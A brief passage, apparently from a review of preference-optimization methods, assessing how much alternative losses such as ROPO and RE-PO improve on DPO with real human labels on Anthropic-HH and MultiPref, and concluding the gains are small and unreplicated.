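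The best evidence on human labels in the cross-paper table is the Anthropic-HH column without added label flips, where the sigmoid loss and ROPO's loss beat DPO by less than two points. On MultiPref, RE-PO's gains were below five points. The measured gains from changing the loss on real human labels are therefore a few points at most, and none is backed by repeated training runs from an independent group.
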